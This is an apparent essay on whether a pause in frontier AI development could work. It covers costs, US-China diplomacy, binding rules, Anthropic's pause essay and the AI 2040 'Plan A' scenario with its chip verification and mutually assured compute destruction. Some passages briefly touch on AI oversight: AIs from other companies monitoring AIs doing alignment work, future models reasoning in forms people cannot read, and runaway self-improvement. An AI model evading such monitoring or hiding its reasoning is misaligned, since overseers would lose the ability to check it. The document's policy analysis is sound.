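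Jobs and trust therefore explain the differences between countries better than income does, though a few dozen countries are too few to separate the causes reliably. If that is right, growing richer would not by itself make people want a pause. Support for a pause might fall if AI created jobs and rise if it destroyed them.

### What a slowdown would cost

The world will spend more than $2 trillion on AI in 2026, according to a projection cited by GZERO Media. That is more than 1.5% of world output. During a pause, companies could still sell the models they have, but they would lose the return on data centres built for future models.

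The American economy has also come to depend on this spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the dependence on AI because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment is imported. Without the boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would also have helped other industries. But even if the true effect were half as large, a government facing an election would worry about losing it.

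Investors became less confident in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Falling share prices leave companies with less money for the race to build AGI, which would delay its arrival in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But a slowdown forced by nervous investors would end when their confidence returned, and fear of a recession gives politicians a reason to protect the industry.

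When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, it was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed the paperwork for the sale only days earlier. Critics often suspect that such warnings are marketing, or a way to lock in the leaders' advantage. Whatever the motive, new shareholders will have bought into a growing company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to consider interests besides those of shareholders but does not protect the company from losing customers to a rival.

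President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he fears losing the AI race to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. The public is less committed to the race. Slightly fewer than half of Americans call competing with China on AI extremely or very important, while about eight in ten say the same of keeping AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. In a Pew Research Center survey in June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

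### China and the two summits

China's best models are close behind America's. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* cites Stanford's finding that the gap on difficult benchmarks has shrunk to a few percentage points. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Public rankings may understate the American lead, because companies use some models internally before releasing them. China is still a much closer competitor to America than the Western powers were to Tokugawa Japan for most of that period, and it could take the lead within a year or so if America paused.

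People in 11 of the 15 countries that Public First polled think China is already ahead in AI. They are probably wrong about the best models, but a government that shared this belief would be less willing to accept a pause, for fear of keeping its own country in second place.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

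The most specific promise was that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed to this, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in their published accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An unwritten promise leaves neither side with an agreed text to hold the other to, and none of these promises would limit how powerful either country's models become.

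Ordinary people in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement a pause would need most, also don't prefer international rules to national ones. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between international and national regulation of AI, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

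### Which rules bind anyone?

American federal policy on powerful models is largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks officials to design a scheme in which developers can choose to let the government try certain models first, for at most 30 days, before trusted partners receive them. Companies do not need a licence under the order, according to EM360Tech, a technology news site. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move much too slowly for a technology advancing this fast. He wants mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

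Some laws do have penalties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is one millionth of its value. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce major risks, and it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be a serious loss. Both laws regulate how companies develop powerful AI, but a company could comply with both and still build superintelligence.

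The companies' own safety policies are easier to change, and they can weaken under competition, which restraint would have to withstand. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as TIME reported, partly because rivals were pressing ahead. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

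Export controls are legally binding, and since 2022 they have stopped American firms from selling many of the best AI chips to China. But they restrain a competitor rather than the country that imposes them. The government also adjusts them for commercial reasons. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a fairly advanced chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A longer American lead might make it easier for the United States to pause, though China has less reason to join a pause while the United States is trying to hold it back.

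The rules that most clearly stop anyone from building are local limits on data centres. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects blocked or delayed in three months of that year. Such bans are simple to enforce because a large data centre needs land, a building permit and a power line, but developers can easily avoid them by building elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 to save land and electricity. It resumed in 2022 with stricter conditions, while developers expanded in neighbouring Malaysia.

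Local opponents of data centres mostly object to noise, water use and electricity bills. In the nine-country survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in European countries. Local campaigns could still grow into a larger movement, as protests against German reactors did.

### What Anthropic promised in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that safety research and society could keep up. News reports in June described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause, which goes further than the essay does. Anthropic's main concern in the essay is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor.

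Anthropic committed to researching the systems a pause would need, talking with governments, researchers and other companies, and publishing the results. It "expect[s]" that it would slow down or pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay sets no date or capability level for a slowdown or pause. It says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but leaves all three open.

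The essay also explains why Anthropic does not stop alone. One company could stop immediately, but that would mainly change which company was in the lead. Anthropic thinks cheating on an agreement to stop would be tempting and hard to detect, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. This argument is reasonable, but every other company can make it too, and that is how the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model can end in disaster.

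The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that humans are still here three years after the first call for a pause, and that American unemployment is only 4.3%. These facts are evidence against predictions that the models of 2023 would be catastrophic. But systems that could build their own successors did not exist in 2023 and still do not, so these facts are little evidence about the dangers of such systems.

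Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies agree to one. Competitors who jointly hold back a product are restricting trade, and the courts have been reluctant to accept good intentions as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by appealing to public safety. Congress could solve this by exempting a pause or ordering one.

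### Signatures and resignations

The largest public appeal, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, goes further than Anthropic. More than 130,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. In a survey the institute commissioned, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, about half of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years, and two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to do significant harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards. The institute campaigns on this issue, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but independent pollsters have found similar worries.

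Some employees have put pressure on their companies by resigning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

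The departures of AI researchers have probably affected public attention more than the pace of research. Unlike doctors asked to edit embryos, AI researchers risk no punishment by staying in their jobs, and their employers need them less each year. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. If everyone who worries about safety left, the remaining staff might also be less willing to object.

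### Which conditions are present and which are missing

Several conditions that helped past restraints also exist for AI. The leading countries are rich, and neither the United States nor China faces a serious threat of invasion. A frightened public would support some kind of slowdown. Only a few companies can build the most powerful models, and they are easier to control than gene-editing laboratories because they need scarce chips and large data centres.

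The conditions for restraint that are missing matter more. Past restraints mostly lasted where people gave up little, but restraint on AI would require companies to give up much of their expected growth, and governments would fear losing a military advantage. Consumers would lose less because they could keep today's models, which may be why the public is much more willing to pause than its leaders. The nearest competitor is months behind, no law limits how capable a model may be, and no government can yet check whether another has stopped. Anthropic and the American government have both made restraint on AI depend on what others do, which American restraint on biological weapons never did, so verification is essential for them.

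## A pause on AI in a world that AI has made rich

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026, is the most detailed plan for making a pause on AI both economically viable and verifiable. In it, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and stop improving AI once it matches the best human experts, while people grow extremely rich from the AI they already have. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

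The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario as a recommendation and thinks it plausible enough to aim for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, discusses it at length in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He still recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative he knows of is worse.

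### Slower progress, faster growth

In the scenario, the two governments start the deal in 2029. They halt new training for about six months while engineers set up monitoring, then let companies improve their models gradually but forbid the runaway progress that could follow if AI systems took over AI research. By the mid-2030s the best models match top human experts in almost every profession, and the governments call a second halt. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies monitor them. If the AIs fail to solve alignment, the halt can continue indefinitely, so this pause could also become relinquishment.

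The second halt stops AIs from getting smarter, but companies can still make more of them, which could speed up growth. Suppose AIs start by doing 1% of all work, the amount they do doubles every year, and humans do as much as before. Total output would grow by 1% in the first year, 14% in the fifth and 84% in the tenth. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs.

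Many readers don't believe this. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, doubts that AI will spread through the economy so fast. Mowshowitz thinks the growth figures are too optimistic but that the recommendations would survive slower growth. They might, but the pause would then have to last without much of the wealth that is supposed to make it bearable.

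### Counting chips and publishing research

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories make. They then trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for giant data centres, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can monitor.

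The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead with the remaining 1.5%. Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion, after which it might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Without it, inspectors could still check in person that chips were switched off, but their owners would earn nothing from them while they were off.

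Plan A also requires developers to publish their research. Data centres that train new models would post public logs of their activity. Those that serve customers would stay private, and companies would not release the finished models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Kokotajlo distrusts ordinary audits because a few visiting officials could misread a dangerous experiment, whereas rival companies reading the logs would have good reason to point it out. Publication would also be fast, which matters because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the race ends safely only if each side learns quickly what the other is doing. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought normal auditing would probably be enough, and he thinks full openness is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

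Openness also gives China a reason to agree, because it would get access to American methods. In return, the United States would keep a larger stock of compute. China may not accept that bargain. One critic in thezvi's survey thinks it would agree to equality with the United States but not to being permanently second.

### The growth cap and the dividend

Growth in the scenario becomes so fast that governments limit it to about one doubling a year, because they worry about its effects on society and on the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of America growing by 150% a year while China grows by 100%. If their economies started out equal, America's would be nine times as large after ten years, and America could easily crush China.

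The governments enforce the cap by limiting the total amount of compute and robots and making companies trade for the right to use them. This raises a huge amount of money, which the American government pays out as a citizens' dividend. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. An economy doubling annually would only quadruple in those two years, so most of this 64-fold rise must come from something else, such as the price adjustment or a larger share of output going to the dividend. The $1.6 million figure is better read as a sign that Americans would be very rich than as an estimate of their income.

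Foreigners receive a smaller dividend. Kokotajlo says this is a prediction about what American politicians would agree to, and that he would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

If the agreement collapsed after several years, the race would restart with far more compute than before. Plan A therefore gives each country the means to destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. It calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", echoing the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

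Kokotajlo describes two methods and recommends using both. New chips could be built to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Governments could also put new data centres where the rival could seize them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the rival tried to seize them, staff would probably wreck the chips to keep them from the enemy, which would also take the chips out of use. To disable data centres in northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington.

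Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Under Plan A, governments would consent to the sabotage and arrange it in advance, in the hope that it would not start a war.

Host countries might refuse. Canadian voters, for example, could well object to having thousands of Chinese data centres in their country partly so that America can destroy them. Kokotajlo thinks some country would agree in return for money and influence, since a host government could also seize the data centres.

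Retaliation is meant to be so damaging to both sides that nobody threatens it over a tariff. If China allowed research that Americans thought moderately dangerous, the United States would respond with diplomacy or trade penalties. It would destroy China's compute only to prevent something it feared more than losing its own.

### Why the authors are in a hurry

Plan A does not expect any agreement to last. Alexander cites two arms control agreements, New START, which lasted 15 years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two. He adds that chips and algorithms will keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, and inspections would then no longer work. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would also continue during a pause.

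*AI 2040* gives the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. That is a risk of about 6% a year. At that rate, 80% of such agreements would fail within 25 years and 96% within 50. This is why *AI 2040* proposes spending the decade solving alignment rather than just waiting.

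Reliable lie detection might reduce the risk over time. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's claim that it would make international agreements "more stable than ever", because a leader who planned to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. Kokotajlo acknowledges that powerful people could also use lie detectors to find and remove potential whistleblowers. Whether lie detectors would make agreements safer therefore depends on who has to take the test.

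### How abundance could steady the pause

The most direct argument is that people would have more to lose each year. Kokotajlo notes that if the deal broke down and both sides destroyed the new compute, their economies would fall back towards their 2029 level. Suppose output doubles every year and retaliation undoes all the growth since the deal. A country would lose half its output if the deal broke down after one year, 88% after three years, and 97% after five.

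People would also have less to gain from going faster. In Jones's model with γ = 2, unlimited further wealth would raise the well-being of someone 32 times richer than today's average American by less than half a percent. If the AIs also cured major diseases, as Alexander imagines, Bostrom's argument that delay causes deaths would be weaker.

Sharing the proceeds could win over opponents of the pause. Alexander writes that powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone", so governments could offer critics faster growth than they had hoped for without a pause. Workers who lost their jobs would get the dividend, and smaller countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries similarly paid poorer ones to give up CFCs, though on a much smaller scale.

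Abundance would also make it easier for companies to use safer methods of building AI. A safer method might need ten times as much compute as a riskier one. Companies that could not get more chips would be tempted to use the riskier method, but Kokotajlo thinks companies whose compute was growing quickly could meet that need in a year or two.

These arguments work better for ordinary citizens than for leaders. A family with a $1.6 million dividend may not care much about a second doubling of its income. But a president or company head who wants to dominate others cares about having more power than rivals, and that desire doesn't shrink when everyone grows richer. Kokotajlo calls such people the hardest to persuade, but argues that even they have a reason to accept the deal, because none of them can be sure of winning a struggle for total control.

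### The dry tinder

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the growth in compute could make the end of the pause more dangerous than having no pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures of dry tinder to help people study and guide the flames.

Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway AI progress about five times faster. In its scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson applies the estimate once for each tenfold increase.

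| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of runaway progress | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | A year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

Other things that could fuel a race would accumulate too. Companies would publish algorithms that regulators thought too dangerous to use, and anyone could use them if the deal ended. More companies and countries would also have the means to race. Each would know that a rival could overtake it within a week, so each would have a reason to move first. Wealth could therefore make governments more nervous, even though it made their citizens content.

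How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. If an unrestrained race were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be worse. Davidson contrasts this with a world where limited compute would have prevented runaway progress and the risk of extinction was only 10%. In that world, building so much compute under Plan A could create the danger the plan was meant to prevent.

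### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Destroying compute is supposed to prevent this fast race, but Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to suffer the same in return. Under Plan A, that fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres by doing so.

Retaliation would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because a country that kept its factories and robots could rebuild quickly. Forethought concludes that this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that the chip maker Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to loosen controls on chip exports, and expects far greater pressure against wrecking an entire economy.

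China would have another reason not to retaliate. By 2040 in the scenario, it has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Each country keeps a protected reserve equal to what it had before the deal, and China's reserve is a tenth of America's. If China retaliated, it would therefore go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

A rough calculation suggests that retaliation could still be rational. Suppose people are 32 times richer than today's average American, and retaliation takes them back to today's level. With death counted as zero, as in Jones's model, they would lose 14% of their well-being at γ = 2 and 37% with log utility. They should therefore retaliate if they think the chance that the cheat's project kills everyone is higher than that percentage. However, this assumes that the economy returns smoothly to today's level.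 If only 8% of people had jobs and machines did the rest of the work, destroying the machines could leave people much worse off than they are today. Even if the economy did return smoothly, a government that saw a 5% risk of extinction would do better not to retaliate.

Kokotajlo accepts that countries might hold back. In his scenario, a new American president strongly supports AI, and after some real progress on alignment, some American companies say they can reach superintelligence safely and start trying. Other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies. Kokotajlo argues that this would still be better than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to study the problem and the remaining risk would be fairly low.

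The extra years would be a real gain, but if governments did not retaliate, that would not show that the risk was low. They might have become too dependent on their machines to give them up, and they might tolerate more danger as they grew richer.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible and avoid the delay while leaders decide. But a false alarm could destroy most of the economy. Governments would also have to trust an AI with that decision, even though the treaty exists because they do not yet trust AI.

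### Better algorithms instead of more chips

Davidson would instead ban new compute and chip factories at first and let algorithms improve slowly. If the deal broke down, countries would first need time to build the extra chips. Governments could also change course later by allowing more chips, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy data centres and factories that had become extremely valuable.

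Kokotajlo called this a "very reasonable alternative" and shares some of Davidson's worries. He gave two main reasons for preferring more compute. First, governments can destroy chips, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Second, he suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger numbers of familiar ones, because they could make existing safety methods useless. For example, today's models write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, but more efficient designs might reason in a form people could not follow.

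Davidson agrees that relying on compute is probably safer while the agreement holds, so he and Kokotajlo disagree in large part about how long it would last. Kokotajlo's version would probably be better if the agreement held until alignment was solved. But its authors estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would fail within ten years, and if they are right, Davidson's preference for a slower restart looks sensible.

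### Does stopping AI mean stopping growth?

The forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* objects more broadly that as AI takes over more of the economy, stopping it comes to mean stopping nearly all growth. In the earlier example of AIs whose work doubles every year, holding their number fixed would reduce growth by one percentage point in the first year and by 84 points in the tenth. Voters who would accept a pause at the beginning might refuse one ten years later.

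Plan A largely avoids this problem, because it limits how capable AIs become but lets their number grow. Alexander argues that the economy would still grow faster during the slowdown than most of its opponents expect it to grow without one. This will not persuade people who doubt that AI can produce such growth, since they see a slowdown as a certain loss with no real gain to offset it. Plan A also loses this advantage once someone cheats, because retaliation would stop growth when the economy relied on AI most.

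Investors might sell before they knew how much growth the deal allowed. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader guessed that news of Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as if governments had decided to dismantle the whole AI chip industry. Another replied that investors would also see a good chance of progress resuming soon. But a government would have to survive any crash before it had a dividend to distribute.

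### Shutting AI down instead

The scenario includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which bans new AI models but lets people keep using existing ones. Kokotajlo thinks even under Plan S, AI would change the economy about as much as the internet did, over roughly 20 years. He prefers Plan A because he doubts governments would keep to a complete ban for decades, and because a secret project might eventually overtake a world that had stopped developing new models. He says he would favour something much closer to Plan S if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades.

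Supporters of a shutdown think it would be easier to enforce because the rule is simple. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep deciding which new methods were safe. A reader of the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased chatbots and an offshore data centre that harms fish. By the time they investigate, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. Kokotajlo himself considers mistaken approvals the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

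Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, sees Plan A as a possible route to Plan S. According to thezvi, he doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI down.

Plan S lets companies keep building data centres to run existing models, so the chips needed for rapid AI development would still be there if the agreement failed. The reader who imagined the Indian company therefore proposed destroying many of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed agreement. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if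 nobody else had many.

The reader also hoped that a century-long pause would leave America and China as friendly as France and Germany are now. The loss from waiting that long depends on how much people value the future. At a real interest rate of 2%, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of a benefit by 18%, and a hundred-year delay reduces it by 86%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty from the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would also give up much more wealth than Plan A. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, whereas Plan A would publish AI research. People could keep using current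 applications, but companies could not create the expert-level AIs that pay for Plan A's dividend.

### Wealth before, during and withheld

These proposals all start in the same rich world but differ in how much wealth people would gain during the pause and how much they would have to forgo.

| Proposal | Wealth during the pause | Wealth withheld | If the agreement breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
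| Plan A | Output up to doubling every year | Growth above the cap, and whatever superintelligence could add | A much faster race, unless rivals destroy the new compute |
| Davidson's alternative | Gains from better algorithms on existing chips | Growth from more chips and robots | Countries must first build more chips |
| Plan S | Gains from existing models, perhaps comparable to the internet | Growth from expert-level AI and superintelligence | A faster race if companies have built many more data centres |
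| Draft treaty | Gains from current AI applications | Growth from expert-level AI and superintelligence | Depends on how many chips exist, but research should have advanced less |

Wealth that people have before a pause helps them bear its cost. It helps less if it consists of shares in AI companies, because the pause would lower their value. The historical cases mostly concern wealth that people had before they gave up a technology. Germans could afford to close their reactors, for instance, but they did not get richer by closing them.

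Wealth withheld by a pause adds to the pressure to defect, while wealth gained during it gives a potential cheat more to lose. Suppose a country that cheats and escapes punishment gains G, and one that suffers retaliation loses L. If q is the chance of retaliation, cheating does not pay as long as

q × L > (1 − q) × G.

When the gain from cheating equals the loss from retaliation, the chance of retaliation has to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If growth during the pause makes the loss nine times as large as the gain, a chance of just over 10% is enough. On this calculation, abundance makes the pause much easier to enforce, as long as retaliation remains likely enough. But the country that retaliates also loses more as it grows richer, so it may become less willing to act. If the chance of retaliation fell from 60% to 5% over the same period, cheating would become worthwhile even though the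 penalty had grown ninefold.

A country's threat to retaliate against a cheat would be easier to believe if the country put more of its growth into things like houses and vaccines, and less into chips. Retaliation would destroy chips, robots and factories, but people would keep the houses that robots had built and the vaccines that AIs had discovered, so the country would lose less by punishing a cheat. Houses and vaccines also would not speed up a later race. The drawback is that the country would grow more slowly than Plan A allows.
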